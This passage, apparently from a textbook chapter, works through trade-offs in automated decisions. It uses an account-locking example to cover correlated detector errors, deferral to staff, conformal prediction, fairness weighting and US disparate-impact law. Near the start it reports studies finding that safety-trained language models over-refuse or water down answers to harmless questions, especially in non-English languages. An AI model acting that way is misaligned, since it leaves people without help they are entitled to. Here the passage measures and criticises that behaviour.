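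Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. The most striking example is Airavata, an Indian model that gave unsafe answers to 9% of hateful prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% of hateful prompts overall. But the pattern isn't universal. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers most often to prompts about Jewish people, and Llama-3.1-8B gave them more often to prompts about women (0.20%) than to prompts about Muslims (0.04%).

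Gaps as small as the one between women and Muslims are hard to trust. The two judges' results had a correlation of 0.99 for refusals but only 0.36 for unsafe answers. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of unsafe answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, a difference several times larger than that gap.

The human check is inconclusive. One of the researchers examined 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and reports siding with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. These counts add up to more than 50, so either the check used a looser standard for agreement than for disagreement, or it included cases on which the judges agreed. The audit also used only English prompts and omitted the leading commercial models.

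### What safety training costs in six languages

Safety training can worsen a model's answers to harmless questions, for example by making it leave out useful details. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure this loss in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared four large models with versions that lacked the safety behaviour, using 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky. For each pair of answers, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, picked the more helpful one. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of pairs in which it picked the answer from the version without the safety behaviour. A separate test measured how much safety training reduced harmful answers in each language.

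In most of the comparisons, safety training reduced the usefulness of answers more for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. Many of them also got less protection, and Yoon and colleagues call this combination a double penalty. Chinese speakers got almost as much protection as English speakers, but their answers still lost more usefulness in most of the models. Refusals explained much of the loss on the hardest prompts. On the other two sets of prompts, the safety-trained models usually answered, but their answers were less practical and covered less.

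One model family shows the opposite pattern. For Qwen3-32B, the safety burden was 57.4% in English and averaged 47.9% in the other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that often fail to activate outside English, so the lower burden reflects weaker protection rather than better training. Similarly, catching less in A means fewer locks for innocent customers but lets more thieves through. An auditor who measured only the burden would count the weaker protection as an improvement.

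The study's most carefully controlled experiment also goes against its main conclusion. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 examples unrelated to safety. The penalty from safety training was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. They excluded Korean because the models' output in it was unusable. The larger penalty in English isn't surprising, since all the safety examples were in English. The experiment shows that safety training can affect speakers of different languages unequally, but not that the penalty is generally larger for non-English speakers.

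The percentages are also hard to interpret. If two models were equally good and the judge never declared a tie, each would win half the time, so a figure of 50% could mean that neither is worse. Three volunteers, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, checked about 100 comparisons per language. When neither the volunteer nor the judge declared a tie, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. Nobody checked the Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai comparisons, and all the non-English prompts were machine translations.

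## Weighing reliability against safety and fairness

The account-locking system sometimes crashes, leaving the company without risk scores. The company has to decide in advance whether to lock all suspicious sessions until the system recovers or leave them all open. About 15 of every 100 suspicious sessions are takeovers. If a missed takeover counts as 4 units of harm and a wrongful lock as 1, leaving 100 sessions open causes 60 units and locking them causes 85. Leaving them open is therefore somewhat less harmful. But if ending each lock after half an hour halves its harm, locking causes only 42.5 units, and the company should lock the sessions.

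### Stopping or carrying on

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson shows that safety and reliability can conflict, for example when a system must either retreat to a safe state or carry on at greater risk. She also gives the example of a pressure tank. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. Similarly, the most effective protections against a nuclear bomb detonating accidentally also make it less likely to detonate when somebody wants it to.

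Leveson separates a system's mission from the constraints on how it may pursue it. In her example, a chemical plant that pollutes fulfils its mission but violates a constraint. The account company's mission is to let customers use their money, and keeping thieves out is a constraint. Stopping helps meet the constraint but hinders the mission.

Stopping can also break another safety constraint, because a locked-out customer may be unable to pay for something essential. Leveson describes the same problem with automatic train doors, which must stay closed unless the train is standing at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. The company could look for a similar exception. For example, while the system is down, it could let customers make small payments to people they have paid before.

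Leveson (2026) concludes from her gun example in *Safety-III* that safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. This is true only once the conditions for measuring reliability are fixed, but it explains how a policy can become dangerous without becoming less reliable. For example, if thieves learned that every session stays open during a crash, they would have a reason to cause crashes.

### Combining two detectors

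The company faces a similar choice if it uses two detectors and they disagree. As in the earlier example, two detectors that each miss 10% of takeovers will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent. If the system locks an account when either detector raises an alarm, only that 1% of thieves get through. But if each detector also raises a false alarm on 5% of innocent sessions, the system locks out the customer in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of those sessions. Requiring both alarms locks out fewer innocent customers but lets more thieves through.

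| Rule | Takeovers missed | False alarms | Harm in 2,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 5% | 205 |
| Lock if either raises an alarm | 1% | 9.75% | 178 |
| Lock only if both raise an alarm | 19% | 0.25% | 232 |
| Lock if at least two of three raise an alarm | 2.8% | 0.7% | 46 |

The last column uses the example's 300 takeovers and 1,700 innocent sessions. Compared with using one detector, locking on either alarm stops 27 more takeovers and wrongly locks about 81 more sessions. Locking on either alarm is better than requiring both if a missed takeover is at least three times as bad as a wrongful lock. Otherwise, requiring both is better. The total harm from using one detector is always exactly halfway between the totals for these two rules, so one detector is never better than both.

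Adding a third detector with the same error rates helps much more, because a majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake. All these figures are valid only if the detectors make their mistakes independently.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

In her column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson says that virtually every accident she has examined involved a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Most such assessments assume that failures are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers whose mistakes are correlated. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of cases and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

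P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With ρ = 0.3, the two detectors both miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of takeovers instead of 1%. By the same formula, they both raise a false alarm on 1.7% of innocent sessions instead of 0.25%. Each rule therefore loses some of the protection it was chosen for, but its drawback also shrinks. For example, requiring both alarms now misses 16.3% of takeovers instead of 19%. If the detectors always made the same mistakes, either rule would work like a single detector.

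A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and the correlation between two models' written mistakes averaged 0.25. They also read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with another method it was slightly higher. A company that buys its second detector from a different developer may therefore gain little unless that detector is also accurate.

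An evaluator can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, the test can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

Adding more detectors also helps less than the independent case suggests. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Asking the same model several times was almost useless, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Among open models from different families, the correlation between the underlying judgments was about 0.6. This is a different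 scale from the correlation between yes-or-no mistakes above. In Li and Hai's simplest model, a majority of infinitely many voters errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is the accuracy of one voter and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For detectors that each catch 90% of takeovers and have a correlation of 0.6, this is 4.9%. With independent mistakes it would be zero.

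A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones presumably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

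Measuring each pair of detectors isn't enough to predict how often all of them will fail together. Suppose three detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 takeovers, and each pair has 10 misses in common, as independence would predict. All three detectors miss 10 takeovers if every pair shares the same 10, but none if each pair shares a different 10. Chen (2026) proves this in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and shows why it matters. If all the models fail together on a share β of questions, no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time.

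Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and because the grading was automatic, an error in the answer key would also look like a shared failure.

Even so, measuring correlations is less urgent for the company than choosing a voting rule that reflects how much harm each of the two kinds of mistake does. Li and Hai compared such rules with majority votes. Choosing the rule by harm, while still assuming that mistakes are independent, achieved 82% of the total reduction in harm. Accounting for shared mistakes achieved the other 18%.

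Shared mistakes also matter for fairness because they can all harm the same people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 employers, compared with 0.3% if the choices had been independent. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the difference was unfair, but anyone whom every employer wrongly rejected had nowhere else to apply. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

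### Passing doubtful cases to people

The system can pass doubtful cases to an employee instead of always deciding itself whether to lock an account. Researchers call this deferral, abstention or selective prediction. A language model's refusal is also a kind of abstention, though it usually reflects possible harm rather than doubt about the answer. The designer can plot the system's error rate on the cases it decides against the share of cases it decides. The error rate falls quickly as the system defers more cases if the system's confidence reliably separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

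In the running example, the sessions scored 0.50 are the obvious ones to defer, since the system is wrong about half of them.

| Sessions the system decides | A: share decided | A: error rate | B: share decided | B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 12% | 100% | 6.8% |
| All except those scored 0.50 | 85% | 5.3% | 94% | 4.0% |
| Only those scored 0.02 | 50% | 2% | 70% | 2% |

Deferring the 0.50 sessions reduces the difference in error rates from 5.2 points to 1.3. But it makes 15% of sessions in A wait for an employee, compared with 6% in B. Among innocent customers, 9.4% wait in A and 3.3% in B. This replaces some of the inequality in mistakes with inequality in delays, which is probably an improvement if employees answer within minutes, but not if customers wait all weekend.

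The table also leaves out the employees' mistakes. If they judged 90% of the deferred sessions correctly, the combined error rate of the system and employees would be 6% in A and 4.4% in B. If they guessed, it would return to 12% and 6.8%, and customers would have waited without any reduction in errors.

A company that wants to limit harm should defer the cases with the highest expected harm, which aren't always the ones its system is most likely to get wrong. The system makes the wrong decision for 10% of the sessions scored 0.10 and 10% of those scored 0.90. It leaves the first group open, where a mistake does 4 units of harm, and locks the second, where a mistake does 1. The expected harm is therefore 0.4 units for a session scored 0.10 and 0.1 for one scored 0.90. Employees should first review the sessions scored 0.50, where the expected harm is 0.5 units, and then those scored 0.10.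 A review is worthwhile only if it does less harm than the automatic decision, counting the employee's own mistakes.

### Deferral can widen the gap between groups

Deferral does not always reduce differences in accuracy. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested deferral on five image and text datasets in which models were known to learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

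As the models deferred more cases, their average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst-served group usually gained less than the others. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, deferring half the cases raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On a dataset for identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, deferral lowered the worst-served group's accuracy.

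Deferring low-confidence answers can lower accuracy for a group when the model is confident about its mistakes. Each answer can be represented by a number whose size is the model's confidence, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Deferral removes the answers closest to zero. If one group's numbers follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the model is right about 84% of the time, and deferring everything between −1 and 1 raises that to 96%. If another group's curve has the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because most of the confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric curves, deferral raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

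Accuracy cannot fall in this way if the scores are calibrated within each group, because the least confident answers are then wrong most often. The account system therefore seems safe, but only if its records are right. If B had 20 unreported takeovers among the sessions left open, its real error rate was 8.8% before deferral, lower than A's. Deferring the sessions scored 0.50 reduces it to 6.2%, higher than A's 5.3%. The company's records would still show 4.0% for B, and no employee would review the 20 sessions, because the system was confident about them.

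Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to do as well as possible on whichever group they performed worst on. Deferral then raised accuracy for every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. This training requires a group label for each example, which a company may not have.

Another approach is to check each new answer without relying on the model's own confidence. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) describe two such checks: whether the case resembles the training examples, and whether the model was accurate on the examples most like it. These checks could catch a confident mistake about an unfamiliar kind of customer, but they would also defer decisions about members of small groups more often, because the training data contain fewer people like them.

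Deferral works for rankings too. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a recruiter who has time to compare only a fixed share of pairs of candidates. The paper's method estimates the probability that the system has put each pair in the wrong order, then sends the riskiest pairs to the recruiter. On four collections of search results, it kept the share of deferred pairs within about 0.2 percentage points of the target, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose. Choosing pairs by entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, sometimes did worse than choosing them at random.

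Ferrara and colleagues also found that the method deferred pairs at similar rates whether the first item was better, the second was better or they were tied. This doesn't show that it would treat groups of people alike. A recruiting system could pass the same check and still send far more comparisons involving women to the recruiter.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

An AI system can use conformal prediction to decide when to defer. The method produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. If the set contains more than one answer, the system can pass the case to a person.

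To build the sets, the company goes back to past sessions with known outcomes that it did not use for training. For each, it calculates how surprising the truth was, which is 1 minus the probability the system gave to the true outcome. A takeover scored 0.90 has a surprise of 0.10, while an innocent session with that score has a surprise of 0.90. The company sorts these values and, for a guarantee of 1 − α from n sessions, takes the value in position

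⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 2,000 sessions and α = 0.1, this is the 1,801st value, which is 0.50. The set for a new session then includes every outcome whose surprise would be at most 0.50. Sessions scored 0.50 get both "takeover" and "innocent", so they go to an employee, and all other sessions get a single answer.

The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are inaccurate, but it requires new sessions to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning roughly that their order makes no difference. This stops being true when thieves change their methods. The guarantee is also only an average over all sessions. In the example, the sets contain the truth for 95.9% of sessions, well above the promised 90%, but for only 82.5% of takeovers in A and 66% in B.

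The company could make the guarantee separately for takeovers in each region, but this might require deferring many sessions to employees. In B, 14 of the 100 takeovers have a score of 0.02, so to cover 90% of them, the set has to include "takeover" even at that score. The system could then never clear a session in B without an employee. In A, it could still clear the 500 sessions scored 0.02, because they contain only 5% of the region's takeovers. Finer scores would probably reduce the number of deferrals, since the example's four scores allow no coverage level between 86% and 100% in B.

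### What an average can hide

A reliability requirement can hide a group in the same way. Suppose a system must succeed for 95% of users, and it succeeds for 97.5% of four fifths of them but only 85% of the rest. It meets the requirement exactly:

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 85% = 95%.

People in the smaller group experience six times as many failures. The smaller a group is, the lower its success rate can be for the same overall average. If the average is 95%, a group that makes up a fifth of users could have a success rate as low as 75%, and one that makes up a twentieth could have a rate of zero.

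The remedy is to set a minimum for each group as well as for everyone together. This need not conflict with a high average. In the example, three of every five failures happen to the smaller group, so improving the system for them could raise the average more than perfecting it for everyone else. The two goals conflict when such improvements are expensive, for instance because the company has little data about the group. Saria and Subbaswamy suggest collecting more representative data and, if nobody knows which groups matter, searching for clusters of cases that the data cover poorly.

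But small groups are also hard to measure. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that an auditor who divides people into ever smaller groups will find gaps that are only noise. In a test of 100 users, the example's rates would mean three failures among 20 people and two among the other 80. If five failures fell on users at random, three or more would land in the group of 20 about 5% of the time. With 500 users and the same rates, the evidence for a gap would be strong. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and show when there are too few cases to detect unfairness. An auditor should report such a result as "unknown" rather than a pass.

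### A system that is never wrong

In the strictest case, a company might demand that a system never make a mistake, and let it answer "don't know" whenever necessary. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that this has a price even in mathematics, where there is no noisy data to blame. They use three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain.
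- A group of people *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The proof uses the task of checking whether a computer program always finishes or might run forever. Call the system A, and suppose for simplicity that A itself always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Now write a program G that does the following:

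1. Ask A whether G always finishes.
2. If A answers yes, run forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered yes, G would run forever and A would be wrong. If A is accurate, it therefore never answers yes, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G always stops, but A can never give that answer. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may not finish, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning and to finding routes through networks.

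A similar limit holds even if the system's answers need not be perfect. Suppose the system always finishes, and may either abstain or estimate the probability that a given program finishes, as long as any estimate is within 25 percentage points of the true value. There is still a program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time, but on which the system must always abstain.

The argument closely follows results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, and it doesn't show that people reason better than machines. If someone asks Alice, an honest person, "Will you avoid answering yes to this question?", she can't truthfully say yes or no. She has to stay silent, and everyone else can then see that the right answer is yes. The person who solves the problem about G also has to trust that A is accurate. If it isn't, the person's proof rests on a false assumption.

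Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Developers could train a new version to answer the question about G, but somebody could then write another program about the new version. The limit might matter in practice if a general-purpose AI system had to check programs that call it.

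This limit hardly matters for locking accounts, because ordinary uncertainty restricts the system much more. Even among the sessions with the lowest score, 2% are takeovers, so with its present information, the system could avoid all errors only by passing every session to a person.

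## Choosing and justifying a compromise

The account company can't avoid all mistakes, so it has to choose which ones to accept. It can discard every design that is worse than another on every measure, draw the trade-off frontier of the remaining designs, rule out those that break a fixed limit, and choose among the rest. Measurements are enough for discarding designs and drawing the frontier. Setting limits and making the final choice also require judgments about how bad each harm is.

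### Drawing the frontier

Locking another 150 sessions in B at random, as in the earlier example of equal lock rates, would stop about 6 more takeovers and wrongly lock about 144 sessions. Locking 150 of B's sessions scored 0.10 would also equalise the rates, but would stop 15 takeovers and wrongly lock 135 sessions. This is better on both counts, so the company can reject random locking without deciding how bad a wrongful lock is.

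Five designs on the frontier, including the three policies compared earlier, show the range of choices.

| Design | Missed takeovers | Wrongful locks | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock only sessions scored 0.90 | 174 | 14 | 45% / 36% | 1.3% / 0.4% |
| Catch less in A | 102 | 86 | 66% / 66% | 6.5% / 3.8% |
| Lock at 0.50 or above | 69 | 119 | 82.5% / 66% | 10.6% / 3.8% |
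| Catch more in B | 52.5 | 267.5 | 82.5% / 82.5% | 10.6% / 20.3% |
| Lock at 0.10 or above | 24 | 524 | 95% / 86% | 38.8% / 23.8% |

The company should discard a design only if the better one is also permissible. Catching fewer takeovers in A means releasing 66 of A's sessions scored 0.50. If the company instead chose the 66 by lottery from both regions, it would miss as many takeovers and wrongly lock as many sessions, but the regions' true positive rates would still differ by 14 points. The lottery is therefore worse on equality and no better on anything else, but it remains an option if the law forbids a different rule for each region.

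CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises against fairness corrections that randomise predictions in clinical tasks, such as scoring how severe a patient's illness is. Locking a customer's account is usually less serious, but customers who lose access to their money would still want a better reason than chance.

### Applying the limits

The company had earlier decided that the system could miss at most 20% of takeovers. It also required the false positive rates in A and B to differ by at most 3 percentage points, with the larger at most 1.5 times the smaller. None of the five designs meets all three requirements.

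The company could meet the limits by locking every session scored 0.50 or 0.90, plus 90 of B's sessions scored 0.10. It would miss 60 of the 300 takeovers and wrongly lock 10.6% of innocent sessions in A and 12.8% in B. At the latest ratings of 4 units for a missed takeover and 1 for a wrongful lock, this design would cause 440 units of harm, compared with 395 for the present system. No design that misses 60 or fewer takeovers would cause less harm. But this design treats the regions differently, and a rule that treated them alike could meet the limits only by locking at least 88% of all sessions.

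### Four ways to choose

The most common method is a weighted sum. The company multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds up the results and picks the design with the lowest total. This assumes that a large enough reduction in one harm can always make up for an increase in another, at a constant rate. The company already weighs missed takeovers against wrongful locks in this way, and it could add w units to the total for each percentage point of difference between the true positive rates.

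Locking ten more of B's sessions scored 0.10 narrows the gap by one point and adds 5 units of harm. The best design therefore leaves the whole 16.5-point gap if w is below 5 and removes it entirely if w is above 5. No value of w makes halving the gap the single best choice, although many people would consider that a reasonable compromise.

Developers can also apply weights while they train a model. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, describe training that minimises

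(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × unfairness,

where unfairness is the distance between two groups' score distributions and λ is a number from 0 to 1. Setting λ to 0.5 doesn't make the two goals equally important, because prediction error and distance have different units.

The distance can also include differences that affect nobody. The distance between A and B is 0.10, but 0.076 of that comes from the part of the scale below 0.50. If the company will never lock sessions with scores that low, making those scores more alike could reduce accuracy without changing how it treats anyone. De Vos and colleagues therefore penalise only differences in the range where the threshold might realistically fall.

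The company can set hard limits and minimise harm within them instead of giving every harm a weight, which is how it arrived at the design with 440 units. This approach suits requirements that people regard as rights. It assumes that no benefit elsewhere can justify crossing a limit, so it matters a lot exactly where each limit is set. To catch the last takeover needed to reach 20%, the company has to lock ten sessions scored 0.10, nine of them innocent. It therefore acts as if a missed takeover were at least as bad as nine wrongful locks, although it rates a missed takeover as equal to only four. Unless the company can explain the difference, it has probably put the limit in the wrong place. Several limits together may also rule out every design.

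Under strict priority, the company ranks its goals and considers a lower goal only when designs tie on all the higher ones. This assumes that no amount of a lesser harm can outweigh even the smallest amount of a greater one. The results here are extreme, because the company must lock all 2,000 sessions, 1,700 of them innocent, if stopping takeovers comes first, and none if sparing innocent customers does. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) warns that developers may settle conflicts haphazardly by letting one principle dominate, without properly weighing the risks and benefits.

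Priority is more useful for breaking ties. For example, the company could split the 90 extra locks between the regions, with 80 in B and 10 in A, without changing the total harm. The false positive rates would then be almost identical at 11.8%, but the gap in true positive rates would grow from 7.5 points to 9. A company that ranks one of these kinds of equality above the other can choose between the designs without knowing how much more the higher-ranked kind matters.

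Finally, the company could choose the design that does the least harm to whichever group fares worst. This requires comparing harms between groups but gives no weight to anyone outside the worst-off group. Here that group is A, which no design based on the present scores can help. Harm in B could therefore rise from 170 units per 1,000 sessions to A's 225 without affecting the choice, so the company needs another rule, such as helping the next-worst-off group. If better data could help A, the company would have to accept 50 more units of harm in B to reduce A's harm by one unit.

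The answer also depends on how the company defines the groups. If it compares only takeover victims, those in B are worse off, and doing everything possible for victims would again mean locking every session.

For account locking, the most defensible method seems to be setting a few hard limits and optimizing a weighted sum within them, provided the company checks how much the sum would improve if each limit were loosened slightly.

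### The cost ratio

Suppose one missed takeover is as bad as c wrongful locks. By the earlier threshold formula, locking a session with risk score s reduces total harm if c is greater than (1 − s)/s. This threshold is 1 for a score of 0.50 and 9 for a score of 0.10.

| Cost ratio c | Least harmful rule | Missed takeovers | Wrongful locks | True positive rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 to 1 | Lock only sessions scored 0.90 | 174 | 14 | 45% / 36% |
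| 1 to 9 | Lock at 0.50 or above | 69 | 119 | 82.5% / 66% |
| 9 to 49 | Lock at 0.10 or above | 24 | 524 | 95% / 86% |
| Above 49 | Lock everything | 0 | 1,700 | 100% / 100% |

Managers need to settle whether the ratio is above or below 9, because the best rule changes there. If one manager puts it at 3 and another at 7, they don't need to resolve the disagreement, since the same rule is best at both values. The company's own ratings have been on both sides of 9, first at 10 and later at 4.

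Once c exceeds 9, catching more takeovers in B also reduces harm, but so does locking A's sessions scored 0.10. The least harmful rule then leaves the true positive rates unequal, at 95% and 86%, so even a company that worried about theft would have to accept more harm to make them equal.

Equality adds no harm when the ratio c is exactly 9, because locking a session scored 0.10 then makes no difference to total harm. It adds little when c is close to 9. At a ratio of 8, equalising the rates by catching more in B adds 16.5 units to a total of 671. At a ratio of 10, the company could equalise them at 86% by releasing 180 of A's sessions scored 0.10, which would add 18 units to a total of 764. Both increases are below 3%, whereas at a ratio of 4 equality adds 21%. If the company believes the ratio is around 9 but can't be more precise, the extra harm is a weak argument against equality.

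Errors in the records can affect the choice as much as the ratio does. If the 20 unreported takeovers in B all scored 0.10, then 40 of the 200 sessions with that score were takeovers. Locking all 200 would break even at a ratio of 4, the company's present rating, and catching more takeovers in B would no longer add any harm. Phoning a sample of customers to check for unreported takeovers could therefore help the company choose more than further discussion of the weights would.

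### Who should set the weights?

The system's designers understand its errors best, but they rarely suffer from them. Their employer isn't neutral either, because a company that refunds stolen money pays for missed takeovers, while its customers bear most of the harm from lockouts. Customers know what a lockout is like, but few have experienced both a lockout and a theft, and they will disagree with each other. A regulator has public authority and can hold competitors to the same ratio, though it knows less about any one system and changes its rules slowly.

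The company can estimate the ratio by asking customers to choose between specific outcomes. It might ask whether they would prefer one €2,000 theft or five innocent people locked out for an evening, then change the number of people until they find it hard to choose. Their answers depend on details such as whether the bank refunds the theft and whether the lockout happens on a weekend, so the questions should vary these details. The company should also repeat some questions in different words, because customers who contradict themselves may not have a stable ratio to report.

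In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a study with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients. The researchers built a model of each participant's preferences and used it to cast that participant's vote on where donations should go. Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, but somebody still had to decide how much weight to give each group's vote.

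In 2019, Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause asked online participants which of two algorithms was more discriminatory, using examples about criminal risk and skin cancer. Demographic parity matched most people's answers better than more complicated criteria. Surveys like this are good evidence of what people will accept, but they are less useful for deciding what is right, because even a perfectly accurate system can violate demographic parity.

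A common objection is that a single number hides a political decision. A ratio of 4 in a configuration file determines how many innocent people lose access to their money so that others don't lose their savings, yet it looks like a technical setting. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly that teams that satisfy a statistical measure of fairness often never ask which notion of fairness they should pursue, or how to involve the people affected.

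The usual reply is that a company that refuses to state weights still implies some through its decisions. If it locks sessions scored 0.50 and leaves those scored 0.10 open, it is acting as if the ratio were between 1 and 9, even if nobody has ever discussed it. This is correct, but the decisions only identify a range, and the company may have chosen its threshold out of habit or on a lawyer's advice. The reply is a good reason to publish the ratio so that people can contest it, but not to let engineers pick it alone.

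Publishing also has a risk. Sanderson and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit what a company discloses about its system. A thief who knows the ratio can calculate the best threshold, though not the score of his own session. The company could tell customers the ratio and show the details of the scoring only to auditors.

### Legal limits in the United States

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a simple ratio test for possible discrimination in employment. Under this four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

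The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group in employment, so it doesn't apply to account locks. If the same figures came from a hiring test, with an open session counting as a job offer, a threshold of 0.50 would select 75% of people in A and 90% in B. That ratio is 0.83, which passes. A threshold of 0.10 would select 50% and 70%, a ratio of 0.71, which fails. An employer that failed could still defend the test as related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker could respond with an equally effective alternative that has less impact.

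Federal policy has turned against this kind of liability, known as disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give it low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. The opinion still accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

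Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A plaintiff must prove that this particular practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less. In effect, the plaintiff has to show that the employer's design isn't on the trade-off frontier. However large the disparity, an employer would avoid liability if its design is on the frontier, or if it has a reasonable case that the alternative costs more or works less well.

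Agencies have started to act on the opinion. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. On 9 December 2026, SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, had approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines. The commission had stated in its regulatory agenda, quoted in the National Law Review, that its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply them.

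Employers still can't ignore unequal effects. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ's opinion doesn't amend the statute or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law. The opinion also doesn't bind the courts.

Separate thresholds for each group are harder to defend legally than the disparities they are meant to correct. De Vos and colleagues observe that such thresholds are an easy way to achieve demographic parity. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

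Abandoning a test can be illegal too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer could be liable for moving a single threshold for everyone to narrow a racial gap.

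A and B are regions, so these rules would not directly forbid a separate threshold for each. But if nearly everyone in one region belonged to the same ethnic group, a court might see the region as a stand-in for ethnicity, and the company's lawyers might then reject the design with 440 units. Since no sensible rule that treats the regions alike meets all the company's limits, it would have to relax a limit, improve its scores or replace some locks with the quick identity check.

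### The European Union's AI Act

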